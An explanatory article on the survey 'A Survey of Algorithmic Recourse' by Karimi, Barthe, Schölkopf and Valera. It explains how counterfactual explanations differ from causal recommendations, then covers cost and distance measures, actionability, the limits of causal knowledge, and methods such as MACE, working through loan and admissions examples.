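# "A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse" by Karimi, Barthe, Schölkopf and Valera

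## What is algorithmic recourse, and what did the survey set out to do?

Algorithmic recourse is a branch of machine learning research about how people who receive an unfavourable decision from an automated system can learn the reason for it, and what they can do to get a better one. *A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi et al., 2022) introduces it with the example of a 28-year-old software engineer who applies for a mortgage. The bank refuses her based on the result of a model that sorts applicants into two groups. She wants to know why she was refused and what she can do to get the loan in future.

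Unless the bank relaxes its policy, she has to make the effort. Karimi and colleagues also consider people in much the same position, such as a defendant waiting for a bail decision, a patient whose prescription depends on a model's output, or a job applicant rejected by a screening tool.

When Karimi et al. began the survey, researchers were using the word "recourse" for several different things and formulating the problem in several different ways. To put this in order, the survey offers one set of definitions, one mathematical statement of the problem, a table of more than fifty technical papers and a list of directions for further work. It covers explainable machine learning, causal inference and optimisation only as far as recourse requires. Karimi et al. argue throughout that the engineer's two questions call for different answers, an explanation and a recommendation, and that most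 existing methods supply only the explanation.

### Classifiers, boundaries and causes

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, here "approve" and "refuse". Its inputs are features, which are recorded facts about a person, such as salary or current debt. Recourse researchers mostly treat the classifier as fixed, so any change has to come from the applicant.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, give a toy example in which a university admits students based on two features, their SAT score (a US admissions test) and their grade point average (GPA). The classifier divides the SAT score by 1500 and the GPA by 3.0, and admits anyone for whom the two results average at least one. A student with an SAT score of 1200 and a GPA of 3.0 averages 0.9 and is rejected. On a plot of SAT score against GPA, the students who average exactly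 one form a straight line, called the decision boundary. The rejected student is below this line and can reach it by raising either the SAT score to 1500 or the GPA to 3.6.

To compare the two routes, suppose that ten SAT points take as much work as a tenth of a grade point. The SAT route then takes thirty such steps and the GPA route six, so the student should work on the GPA. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano recommend the SAT, but only because they multiply 100 by 0.6 and get 600. The error doesn't harm their argument, but it shows how much the advice depends on the weights that somebody assigns to different kinds of effort.

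The sum also ignores that changing one feature can change another. A student who spends a year on mathematics to improve the SAT score will probably improve the GPA as well, so the sum may overestimate the effort needed. To account for this, we need to know how the features affect one another.

A causal graph represents this knowledge with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the mortgage case, one arrow might run from regular debt payments to credit score. A structural causal model (SCM) adds an equation for each variable, which gives its value based on its causes and a term for anything unobserved about the person. The equation for credit score would therefore show how much payments affect the score, while the arrow shows only that they do.

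An intervention is an action that sets a variable to a new value, which also changes everything downstream of it. The engineer can't directly choose a better credit score, but she can raise it by paying her debts on schedule. If someone only edits the "debt payments" number going into the classifier, the "credit score" number stays the same. Karimi and colleagues base their distinction between explanations and recommendations on this difference between editing inputs and intervening.

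### Four earlier definitions

The oldest of the definitions they set out to reconcile comes from a legal argument. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives nobody a legally binding right to an explanation of an automated decision. They proposed that organisations should give one anyway, in the form of a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have led to a different decision without revealing the model's internal workings. For example, a bank would tell an applicant that it refused her loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have made an offer at £45,000. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get a different result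 from the current model.

The third aim is already recourse, though it isn't called that. But the explanation itself holds every other variable constant and uses no causal knowledge, which makes it easy to produce but incomplete as advice. Wachter and colleagues saw part of the problem and suggested calculating a change of income together with a change of career, so that the alternative describes a realistic life.

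Venkatasubramanian and Alfano identify *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* by Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) as the first paper to address recourse explicitly. It defines recourse as a person's ability "to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model". Under this definition, a model can provide recourse to some people and not others, and an auditor can check who has it. A classifier that relies on age may leave some applicants unable to change their outcome. Another may give everyone recourse but require some applicants to raise their income from $50,000 to $1 million.

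When a person can change the decision, Ustun and colleagues list the changes that would reverse it in what they call a flipset. In their example, an applicant can reduce her credit cards from five to three, cut her debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account. They stress that a flipset is not an explanation, because the changes that would reverse a decision need not be the main reasons for it. They also object that the counterfactual explanations of Wachter and colleagues may call for changes that a person cannot make, and that a workable change may still exist when the method fails to find one.

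The point matters in practice in the United States, where a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice giving the principal reason. Ustun and colleagues would add a flipset to the notice. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) gives another argument for this. Lenders commonly pick their reasons with a feature attribution method, which scores each feature by its contribution to the result, but the applicant may have no way to win approval by changing the top-scoring features.

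*Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2019) describes recourse as an "actionable set of changes a person can undertake" to improve their outcome. Its algorithm searches for the smallest such set. It also models how the data are distributed, to keep the suggested changes realistic.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano want recourse to provide much more than a list. They define it as "the systematic process of reversing unfavorable decisions by algorithms and bureaucracies", and add that it must work across a range of possible situations, including ones that have not arisen. In their example, someone needs a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a well-paid job, and the job to look after a family, so one refusal would ruin the whole plan. People who have this kind of recourse know beforehand that they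 could get a bad decision reversed, which lets them make plans that span years. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano call this capacity temporally extended agency, and treat it as part of a good life in both of their philosophical arguments, one from consequences and one from dignity.

Karimi et al. also distinguish recourse in the narrow sense from appeal. A man who defaulted on several loans needs recourse, which means improving his finances. If he repaid on time and the database is wrong, he needs to appeal to have it corrected.

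Karimi and colleagues identify a common aim of helping people improve their circumstances, as recorded in the features, enough to overcome the decision. They therefore define recourse as something a person can achieve if they can understand the unfavourable situation and "accordingly act" to alleviate it. To understand it, the person needs an explanation, which describes where they need to get to, and to act they need a recommendation, which describes how to get there.

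This definition is broader than that of Ustun and colleagues, who excluded explanation, but narrower than what the lawyers and philosophers wanted. It has no clear place for contesting a decision, the second of Wachter and colleagues' aims. "Understand and act" does not rule out an appeal, but the mathematics that follows takes the engineer's recorded features as true and is used to work out how she should change them. Although Karimi and colleagues borrow the phrase "temporally extended agency", their basic formulation concerns one person and one decision by a model that does not change. They leave families acting for patients, and models that change over time, to their closing discussion of future research.

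Not everyone has kept both halves. Kayastha (2025), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describes the subject simply as giving individuals recommendations to reverse unfavourable outcomes.

### Authors, readers and versions

When the survey was published, Amir-Hossein Karimi and Bernhard Schölkopf were at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, and Karimi was also at ETH Zürich. Gilles Barthe was at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, and Isabel Valera was at Saarland University. Karimi wrote the first draft, which he called a "daunting task", with the encouragement of the other three.

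"A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse" is for practitioners, researchers and legal scholars, and its introduction identifies the parts meant for each group. The table of methods and the discussion of how to compute recourse are for practitioners, the definitions are for researchers and legal scholars, and the mathematical formulation is for researchers alone.

*A survey of algorithmic recourse* appeared as a preprint on arXiv on 8 October 2020, with the subtitle "definitions, formulations, solutions, and prospects". The authors revised it on 1 March 2021, the same day *ACM Computing Surveys* received the manuscript. The journal accepted the paper on 20 March 2022 and published it that December as a 29-page article (volume 55, issue 5, article 95). By then the subtitle was "Contrastive Explanations and Consequential Recommendations", but the arXiv listing still shows the old one.

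The texts also differ in substance. Most importantly, the journal version's section on the mathematics cites earlier work by Karimi and others showing that nobody can guarantee recourse without a full specification of the causal relations among the variables. This is because observational data alone do not determine the causal model. Two models may fit the bank's records equally well but predict different outcomes for this particular engineer once she acts, so a plan that succeeds under one may fail under the other.

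The survey's revised preprint already reports the result in nearly the same terms, but only towards the end, among the open problems. The journal version places it beside the formulas that depend on it and states that the rest of the section assumes a known causal model. A reader of the preprint could work through the same formulas without seeing that warning. Weaker guarantees are still possible, because some methods offer recourse with high probability when given a causal graph that omits no hidden common causes.

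The second addition defends explanations that come without recommendations. Both versions say that an explanation is of secondary importance to the person seeking recourse if it does not lead to the least effort. The journal version adds that such explanations are still useful for auditing data, testing a model for robustness or fairness, predicting how a model will behave, finding errors in an organisation's record of someone, and designing molecules. Most of these uses help developers and auditors. Only finding errors in her record would plainly help the engineer, and it is the first step of an appeal.

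The last change in the journal version is a footnote. Both versions state that the field has no common benchmark for comparing methods and propose an online competition to provide one. The footnote adds that several papers had addressed the problem since the survey first went online, and that a public code library now ran many of the methods side by side.

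## Why does the survey separate explanations from recommendations?

Karimi and colleagues reword the engineer's two questions before turning them into mathematics. "Why was I refused?" becomes which profile the bank would have approved, and "What can I do?" becomes which actions would have given her such a profile. Each is then an optimisation problem, a search for the smallest value of some quantity under certain conditions.

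### The two problems

Write x for the engineer's recorded profile and x′ for an alternative profile. The first problem looks for the nearest contrastive explanation:

minimise dist(x′, x) over all x′ in P, subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x) and x′ = x + δ

The classifier h returns 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse", so h(x′) ≠ h(x) means that the bank would approve the alternative profile. The function dist measures how different two profiles are. The set P contains the plausible profiles and excludes combinations that are unrealistic given the training data, such as a 28-year-old with thirty years in her job. The list δ has one change for each feature, and adding it to x changes each feature separately.

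The second problem looks for the cheapest consequential recommendation:

minimise cost(a; x) over all a in A(x), subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x) and x′ = xSCF(a; x)

The search is now over actions. An action a is an intervention on one or more features, A(x) is the set of actions this person can perform, and cost measures the effort an action takes. The last term, xSCF(a; x), is the structural counterfactual, the profile she would have had if she had done a, all else being equal. It replaces x + δ, and computing it requires causal knowledge.

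Anyone who solves the second problem also gets an explanation. To check whether an action works, they have to compute the profile it leads to, and an approved profile is an answer to the first question. That profile may not be the nearest one, and it may be implausible because the survey's second problem leaves out P. An earlier version of the problem, in *Algorithmic Recourse: from Counterfactual Explanations to Interventions* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2021), includes P.

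However, an explanation can't be converted directly into a recommendation. It identifies features x′ that would lead to a different decision, but a person can't necessarily reach x′ by changing each feature that differs from their current features x, because acting on one may change others. The easiest action may also involve something the bank never recorded, such as a training course that leads to a better salary.

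### Abduction, action and prediction

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera use the example of a loan applicant who earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The classifier adds the salary to five times the bank balance and approves anyone whose total reaches $225,000. The applicant's total is $200,000, which is $25,000 short. If the applicant could change each feature separately, approval would require either $25,000 more in salary or $5,000 more in the bank.

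But suppose people in her position save 30% of their salary. Her balance is then 0.3 × salary + U, where U covers everything else that affects her savings. We can work out what a $10,000 raise would do for her in three steps.

The first step, abduction, is to calculate the unobserved term, U, from the bank's records. Thirty per cent of $75,000 is $22,500 and she has $25,000, so her U is $2,500. The extra money may come from frugality or a gift, and the model doesn't distinguish between them.

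The second step, action, replaces the equation for salary with "salary = $85,000" and leaves the equation for the balance as it was.

The third step, prediction, reruns the equations with her own U. Her balance becomes 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000. Five times that balance, plus the new salary, is exactly $225,000, and the bank approves her.

So she needs a raise of 13.3% (the paper rounds it to 14%), not the 33% in the explanation. If she followed the explanation and found a job paying $100,000, her savings would grow too, and she would exceed the threshold by $37,500.

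The action step can also add to a variable instead of fixing its value. Setting the balance to a fixed sum cuts its link with salary, as though she had stopped saving. If she borrows from her family and keeps saving as before, the loan is added to the balance the equation gives. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera call this an additive intervention. Some actions can only be additive. For example, an insulin injection adds to the insulin in a patient's blood but can't switch off the body's own regulation.

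When they measured each change as a share of the feature's range, the nearest approved profile was the one with $5,000 more in the bank. Reaching it took about twice as much effort as the $10,000 raise, even though the raise leads to a more distant profile. They also prove that the intervention requiring the least effort never takes more effort than workable advice taken from an explanation. This holds because such advice is one of the actions that the second problem searches through.

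Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera compared advice from explanations with advice from causal interventions on a German credit dataset, using a causal graph they assumed and equations they fitted by linear regression. One 32-year-old man had asked for a loan of $1,938 over 24 months. Following the explanation meant waiting six years. The intervention that took the least effort was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the loan to 22 months. Across 50 refused applicants, following explanations took 39% more effort on average with one type of classifier and 65% more with another. These figures depend on the assumed graph and on a measure of effort that includes getting older.

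### When the explanation gives bad advice

In the loan example, the change suggested by the explanation is larger than necessary, but it works. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an example in which the suggested change is too small. A lender approves anyone whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1, in standardised units. An applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5, so the gap is 0.5. If spending stayed the same, a rise in income of 0.5 would be enough.

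People who earn more tend to spend more, however. Suppose that each extra unit of income adds α units of spending. A rise of δ then widens the gap by only (1 − α)δ, so the applicant needs a rise of 0.5/(1 − α). With α at 0.6 that comes to 1.25. An applicant who followed the simple advice would raise the gap to 0.7 and get a second refusal. If α is 1 or more, no rise is large enough, since spending grows at least as fast as income. (The inequality that Plečko and colleagues print subtracts the extra spending from the old spending instead of adding it, but their solution is correct.)

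Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera prove that this kind of advice is safe under any causal model if and only if the features the person acts on have no effect on any other feature. In the loan example, putting $5,000 in the bank meets this condition, but getting a raise does not.

### Why recommendations come first

Karimi and colleagues base their distinction on the philosophy and psychology of explanation. They adopt Tim Miller's point, from his review of the social science, that people who ask why something happened usually mean "why this rather than what I expected?" The engineer expected a loan, so a contrastive explanation compares her profile with one the bank would have approved. Such an explanation also tends to be simpler to give than a recommendation.

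The survey draws on David Lewis's view that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. It also uses Peter Lipton's view that explaining why one thing happened rather than another means citing a cause that has no counterpart in the history of the alternative. A classifier's inputs precede and determine its output, so the survey counts them as causes of that output. An explanation can therefore cite the inputs alone, but a recommendation must also account for what caused them.

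This is also why recommending an action is harder than explaining a decision. To explain a decision, the bank needs only its own classifier, but to recommend an action it needs to know how salaries, savings and debts affect one another in people's lives. Karimi and colleagues cite several earlier warnings against ignoring those effects. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), for example, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan criticised the assumption that people can change features independently.

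Karimi et al. argue that recourse should aim first to find the recommendation that works with the least effort, together with the explanation that results from it. They concede that researchers often look for explanations instead, because they lack the causal knowledge needed to find such recommendations. The argument is persuasive for the engineer, since she has to make the effort. But a recommendation is reliable only if the causal model behind it is accurate, and getting an accurate model is the main difficulty.

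### Two models that no data can tell apart

The survey includes a warning that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true structural equations. This is Proposition 2 in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020). It holds for any kind and amount of data, unless the action affects no other feature.

They prove it with two three-variable models that agree on everything an observer or experimenter could measure. For the same person and action, one model predicts that the third variable will be 0, and the other predicts K, which can be any positive whole number.

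Plečko and colleagues have a simpler pair of models, in which a person needs a score of at least 1 on a test and can take a training course beforehand. Without the course, the person's score is U, which varies from person to person and follows a bell curve centred on 0. The course changes the score to 1 + U in model A and to 1 − U in model B. In model B, it therefore helps weak candidates a great deal but lowers the scores of strong ones.

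Because the bell curve is symmetric, people who have taken the course have the same spread of scores in both models. A randomised trial can't separate the models either, since we see each participant's score with the course or without it, never both. But for someone who scored 0.5 without the course, model A predicts 1.5 and a pass if they take it, while model B predicts 0.5 and another failure.

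Even the true equations are sometimes not enough to predict the outcome of a person's action. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that several values of the unobserved term may fit that person's record, and these can lead to different outcomes.

For the engineer, getting the raise takes about half the effort of depositing $5,000, but it is less certain to work. If she saved only 20% of the raise, her total would be $220,000 and the bank would refuse her again. The deposit doesn't depend on an equation for her savings.

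### Settling for high probability

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues respond by giving up the guarantee. Both of their methods assume that the causal graph is known and that no hidden factor affects more than one feature.

One method estimates how an action would affect a specific individual. It assumes that each feature is a function of its causes plus random noise that follows a bell curve. Since the function is unknown, the method models it with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Averaging over the possible functions gives a range of profiles that the person might have after acting. The classifier returns a score between 0 and 1, and the action must bring the expected score above 0.5 by a safety margin. A wider margin makes failure less likely but the recommended action more demanding.

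The other method makes no assumption about the form of the equations, but it estimates the action's average outcome for people similar to the applicant instead of the outcome for her. These people match her on every feature that the action doesn't change, and a neural network models the features that do change. This discards some of what the bank knows about her. In the loan example, people earning $85,000 have an average balance of $25,500 if U averages zero, while the engineer would have $28,000. If the recommendation were based on the average person, she would therefore be told to get a raise of $15,000.

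The experiments used simulated data, so each recommendation could be checked against the true equations. Three simulations had three variables each, one with linear equations, one with non-linear equations, and one with noise that was not simply added on. A fourth imitated German lending with seven features, including income, savings and loan amount. For comparison, two simpler methods fitted a single best guess of each equation and treated it as true. The table gives the percentage of people whose recommended action led to approval, over 100 runs per setting. Cost is the size of the change relative to each feature's range.

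| Method | Linear | Non-linear | Non-additive noise | Lending, linear classifier | Cost in lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 15.8 |
| Best guess, linear | 100 | 54 | 98 | 19 | 15.4 |
| Best guess, flexible | 90 | 91 | 70 | 41 | 15.6 |
| Gaussian process | 100 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 18.0 |
| Similar people | 89 | 98 | 100 | 94 | 23.7 |

The lending results are the strongest evidence for the probabilistic methods. The linear guess recommended actions that took slightly less effort than the true minimum, and four out of five failed. The Gaussian process always succeeded on this task, with about 14% more effort than the minimum. The gap was smaller with other classifiers. With a random forest, for example, the linear guess succeeded 94% of the time. All of these results depend on having the right causal graph, which the experimenters supplied.

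### Applying again under different conditions

A structural counterfactual holds everything unobserved about a person constant. Plečko and colleagues object that some of those unobserved factors have changed by the time the person reapplies. Their example is a student who fails an exam, goes to office hours, and retakes the exam two weeks later. The student's ability is the same, but sleep and stress may have changed.

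In their model, the score is twice the student's ability, minus stress, plus sleep, plus 1 for attending office hours, and the pass mark is 1. A student who skipped office hours scored 0. The structural counterfactual adds 1 to that score and predicts a pass. But if sleep and stress are redrawn for the second attempt, the chance of passing is only one half.

The objection matters because the action that takes the least effort tends to leave a person right at the threshold. The engineer's $10,000 raise brings her to exactly $225,000, so one unexpected bill before she reapplies would get her refused.

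Earlier researchers had partly acknowledged this. Karimi and colleagues mention in a footnote that recommendations usually assume the world stays the same, and Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues suggested that the method based on similar people may suit cases where circumstances change between loan applications. Plečko and colleagues include the change in the problem itself. They divide the unobserved term into a fixed part and a part that is redrawn, and use a parameter, τ, to set how closely a person's rank among comparable people at the second application follows their rank at the first. When τ = 1, the rank stays the same, as in a structural counterfactual, and when τ = 0, the new rank is independent of the old one.

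A lender can't learn τ from ordinary records, but it can try several values and see how much the predictions vary, as Plečko and colleagues did with data on 10,459 applicants for home equity credit. It can also collect records of the same people before and after they act, which Plečko and colleagues call recourse data. Such data make the negative result of Proposition 2 less severe. If nearly everything unobserved about a person is fixed, the second record comes close to showing the outcome that a randomised trial could never show. But the lender must first give people advice without this knowledge, and it will only ever have such records for people it refused.

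### When the causal graph is uncertain too

The probabilistic methods need a causal graph, but the data often fit more than one. In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, which Karimi co-wrote, Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) give the example of a mortgage applicant whose data fit both a graph in which savings reduce debt and one in which debt prevents saving. The action that takes the least effort under each graph fails under the other. Setting both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but succeeds under both graphs.

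Li and colleagues propose a strict method, which accepts only actions that succeed under every candidate graph, and a looser one, which accepts actions that succeed under a chosen share of them. In the hardest test, with 20 variables and 20 candidate graphs, the strict method found an action for 341 of 1,000 simulated people, and 251 of those actions worked. When success was required under only 80% of the graphs, 436 people received a recommendation, but only 184 of the actions worked. The number of people who would have made the effort for nothing therefore rose from 90 to 252. All 436 recommendations had passed the looser method's checks, but those checks let an action fail under up to four graphs, and the true graph could be one of them.

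Whether the strict method finds an action also depends on what people can change. In a simulated lending problem with four candidate graphs, it found one for 94% of applicants when they could change their savings directly, and for 20% when they could not.

### How people use the advice

All of these comparisons use simulations or stored records. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) tested explanations on people. Participants played career counsellors for students whose internship applications an algorithm had rejected. They read the rejection letter and chose courses for the student to take before reapplying, aiming to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible. The algorithm had no information about when the college offered each course.

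Some letters contained a contrastive explanation, and others contained only reason codes, a list of the features that had counted most. Both led to similar acceptance rates. But when the timetable clashed with the courses the contrastive explanation pointed to, participants who had read it chose plans that took longer than those based on reason codes. Giving participants two contrastive explanations raised the acceptance rate, but their plans still took longer. Participants nevertheless liked reason codes least.

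The experiments did not include causal recommendations, so they don't test the survey's claim that recommendations should come first. They do suggest that recommendations, like explanations, may call for changes a person can't make. Upadhyay and colleagues, drawing on Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, describe an applicant who learns that $10,000 more income would get her the loan, but can't take on more shifts because she has children to look after. She might have qualified by using less of her credit limit, but the explanation didn't include that option. A structural causal model would predict the effects of the extra shifts more accurately, but the bank could still recommend those shifts if nobody had told it about her children.

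## How does the survey classify recourse problems and methods?

The survey's main reference tool is a table of 60 methods, one per row, in order of date. They run from March 2014 to November 2020, with 48 of them from 2019 or 2020. For each method, Karimi and colleagues record which types of classifier it works with, what limits it can place on its suggestions, which kinds of data it handles, how it searches, how much access to the classifier it needs, and which of its properties the original paper analysed. The last column shows which methods have public code.

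Karimi and colleagues use symbols to rate each method's support for different classifiers, limits and data on four levels: tested in the original experiments, a natural extension of the method, partial, or none. They count a method that needs only a classifier's decisions as supporting every type of classifier, even if its authors tested only a few. Practitioners should therefore check whether anyone has tested the combination they need.

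Most of the methods produce only explanations. The exceptions include the two causal methods described above, which the table lists as MINT and Probabilistic Recourse. Differentiable classifiers, such as neural networks, are the best supported. With these, a program can calculate which small change to the inputs would raise the score most. Few methods support many of the limits. Karimi and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking, because the methods address different settings.

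The journal version cites papers from 2021 and 2022, but its table only covers work up to November 2020. Anyone who uses the table to choose a method today will miss the six years of work since then.

### Measuring distance and cost

Explanations minimise distance, and recommendations minimise cost. To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), then add up the results:

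dist(x′, x) = Σ |x′ₖ − xₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD is the median of people's differences from the median. Suppose five applicants earn $55,000, $65,000, $75,000, $80,000 and $200,000. The median is $75,000, and the differences from it are $20,000, $10,000, $0, $5,000 and $125,000, so the MAD is $10,000. The MAD would still be $10,000 if the top earner made $2 million.

Suppose also that the MAD of bank balances is $5,000. The loan applicant in the earlier example needed either $25,000 more in salary, a distance of 2.5, or $5,000 more in the bank, a distance of 1. She could also combine a $10,000 rise in salary with $3,000 more in the bank, a distance of 1.6. The deposit alone is the nearest option, and in general this measure favours changing few features.

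For cost, the survey prints a formula from Ustun and colleagues, the maximum percentile shift:

cost(a; x) = maxₖ |Qₖ(xₖ + θₖ) − Qₖ(xₖ)|

Here θₖ is the change in feature k, and Qₖ gives the share of the population at or below a given value of that feature. If the applicant moves from the 50th to the 55th percentile in salary and from the 40th to the 60th in savings, the cost is 0.20, the larger of the two shifts.

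The measure is useful for audits because it is easy to interpret. A minimum cost of 0.25 means that the person must move at least one feature by 25 percentiles or more. Ustun and colleagues used it to compare a credit model trained on everyone with one trained without anyone under 35. The median cost for young adults was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second.

Karimi and colleagues add that such a measure reflects how hard it is to reach unusual values. In their example, going from the 50th to the 55th percentile in school grades is easier than going from the 90th to the 95th. But the formula they print charges 0.05 for both. The idea belongs to another measure from Ustun and colleagues, the total log-percentile shift, which adds up this quantity over the features:

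log [(1 − Qₖ(xₖ + θₖ)) / (1 − Qₖ(xₖ))]

A student who moves from the 50th percentile to the 55th overtakes a tenth of the students ahead, while one who moves from the 90th to the 95th overtakes half of them. The formula gives log(0.45/0.50) = −0.105 for the first student and log(0.05/0.10) = −0.693 for the second. These values have the right sizes but the wrong signs, so a program that minimised them would pick the hardest changes. Inverting the fraction gives costs of 0.105 and 0.693, the second between six and seven times the first.

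Karimi and colleagues argue that distance and cost are different. Distance is usually the same in both directions, but cost may not be, since spending $500 is easier than saving it. A patient who takes too much headache medicine may also make more effort than one who takes the right dose, yet still have the headache.

Researchers still use distance as a substitute for cost. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) calculates "recourse cost" by dividing each numerical change by the feature's standard deviation and adding 1 for every category that changes. *RecourseBench* (2026), a framework for comparing methods, represents cost as the straight-line distance between the old and new profiles. Neither formula accounts for how hard a change is for the person making it.

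In *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) write that nobody had seriously benchmarked cost functions, either computationally or against human judgement. They propose four metrics to check whether popular cost functions meet minimal requirements, and extend current approaches by using large language models in place of human labellers. Most recourse methods assume that a cost function is available, so a bad one undermines any claim to have found the easiest action.

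### What a person can change

The survey divides features into three types. Actionable features are those the engineer can change directly, such as her bank balance. Mutable but non-actionable features, such as her credit score, are those she can change only indirectly. Immutable features, such as her birthplace, are those she cannot change at all.

The actions available to someone may also depend on other facts about them. A person's age can only increase, and a patient may need to control their blood pressure before heart surgery. Karimi and colleagues write these conditions as logical rules that define the set of available actions, A(x).

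They distinguish actionability from plausibility with the example of a PhD student from the Middle East who is refused a US visa to attend a conference. Students from other countries with the same field and academic record get visas, so a profile like the student's with a different birthplace is plausible, but the student can't change where they were born. Conversely, people may be able to act in ways that give them a very unusual profile, which the classifier can't judge with confidence.

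Methods check plausibility in three main ways. The loosest check only requires each feature to be within its permitted range. A stricter one requires the whole profile to resemble the bulk of the data, and a third accepts only profiles that belong to real people in the dataset or are close to a typical example.

The survey's three types do not account for differences between people. For example, the applicant at the end of the previous section could not take on more shifts because of her children, although income is normally actionable. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), Budde, Majumdar and colleagues address such cases by asking people about their circumstances before calculating any advice. Valera co-wrote both that paper and the survey.

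Each person first says which features they can't change, and the method excludes these. The person can then rank the remaining features by difficulty or score each one. The scores become weights in the cost function, so if someone finds saving twice as hard as earning, a change in savings gets twice the weight of a change in income.

Budde and colleagues found that excluding features could substantially reduce how often recommendations worked and how plausible the resulting profiles were. Weighting features had a smaller effect, but the method sometimes still recommended changing the feature a person least wanted to change. With personal limits, they also found differences between social groups in effort and plausibility that the general rules had hidden. Asking people is still worthwhile despite the lower success rate, because advice to work more shifts doesn't help someone who can't.

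Methods can also deal with unknown preferences by offering several suggestions, and the table shows which ones support this diversity. Some run the same search repeatedly from different starting points, while others require each new suggestion to differ from the earlier ones. The table also covers sparsity, which means changing few features. Many researchers consider short lists of changes easier to understand, but Karimi and colleagues note that not everyone agrees they are better.

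### How the methods search

An ideal method would find the smallest possible change (which the survey calls optimality), find an answer for everyone who has one (perfect coverage), run quickly (efficient runtime), and need little access to the classifier (efficient access). Every method compromises on at least some of these properties. Even restricted versions of the problem, such as those for neural networks or large collections of decision trees, are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

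The survey distinguishes four main levels of access to the classifier. A method may need only the classifier's decisions, or also its class probabilities, its gradients (how the score responds to small changes in each input), or all of its internal parameters. Of the 60 methods, 24 need only decisions and nine need all the parameters. The level of access matters if an outside company wants to offer recourse, because a bank is unlikely to share its model or training data, or even to allow unlimited queries.

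The main families of methods make different compromises:

| Family | How it searches | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | Adjusts the profile in small steps that improve the score | Suits neural networks | May stop at an answer that is only the best nearby |
| Model-based | Trains a second model to turn refused profiles into approved ones | Fast for each new person | Misses some people and handles mixed data badly |
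| Integer programming | Writes the problem as linear rules over whole-number choices | Usually optimal, with full coverage | Needs linear rules and all parameters |
| Verification-based | Asks a logic solver whether a suitable profile exists | Usually optimal, with full coverage | Needs all parameters and can be slow |
| Heuristic | Uses rules of thumb, such as "evolving" a set of candidate profiles | Often needs only decisions | Usually can't prove that its answer is the best |

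### A worked example: MACE

In *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019) introduced MACE, a verification-based method that first translates the classifier into a logical formula. For a decision tree, the formula describes the conditions along each path and the decision at its end. For a neural network, it describes the calculation at every unit.

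MACE then combines three conditions: the classifier must approve the profile, the profile must be within distance δ of the person's current one, and it must obey any extra rules, such as keeping age the same. A logic solver either returns a profile that meets all three or proves that none exists.

Distances run from 0 to 1, and MACE starts with δ = 0.5. If the solver finds a profile within that distance, MACE next tries 0.25. If not, it tries 0.75. Each step halves the range in which the minimum distance can lie.

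Suppose the loan applicant can change only her bank balance, and that balances in the data range from $0 to $100,000. A distance of 0.5 is then a deposit of $50,000. The solver finds an approved profile within $50,000, and again within $25,000, $12,500 and $6,250. It finds none within $3,125 or $4,687.50. After six questions, MACE knows that the smallest sufficient deposit is between $4,687.50 and $6,250. (The true figure is $5,000.)

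After n questions, the remaining range is 1/2ⁿ. Sixteen questions leave about 0.000015 and seventeen leave about 0.000008, so a precision of 0.00001 takes seventeen. In the example, this narrows the deposit to within 76 cents. Ten times the precision would take only three or four more questions.

The experiments used three datasets and 500 people with unfavourable predictions for each classifier. MACE found a plausible alternative for all of them. On the Adult dataset, which concerns income, the integer-programming software of Ustun and colleagues found one for 18% of people under one distance measure and 0.4% under another. It found one for everyone in the other two datasets. The shortfall on Adult was partly because the software didn't fully support features with several categories. When both methods found an answer, MACE's was 5% to 91% closer on average, depending on the dataset and the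 distance measure.

This makes MACE slow. At the highest precision, it took up to 25 seconds on average for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. For a neural network with only two hidden layers of ten units, it averaged up to 44,470 seconds, or more than twelve hours, for a single explanation. The MACE paper's text gives a maximum of three hours, but its results table contains the higher figure. Searching the dataset for the most similar approved person took less than seven seconds, although that person was usually much further away.

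The experiments also show how much the choice of distance measure affects the advice. With a random forest on the Adult data, the nearest approved profile had a different age for 13% of people when distance was the number of features changed, and for 84% when it was the largest change in any one feature. A rule against changing age is easy to add, but under the second measure it put the nearest approved profile 33% further away on average for the people affected.

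The MACE paper treats actionability as part of plausibility, but the survey later separated the two. MACE also changes each feature independently, so the applicant's $5,000 deposit is an explanation in the survey's sense. MINT uses the same type of solver but calculates the causal effects of each action, so it can produce recommendations.

### How researchers use the survey

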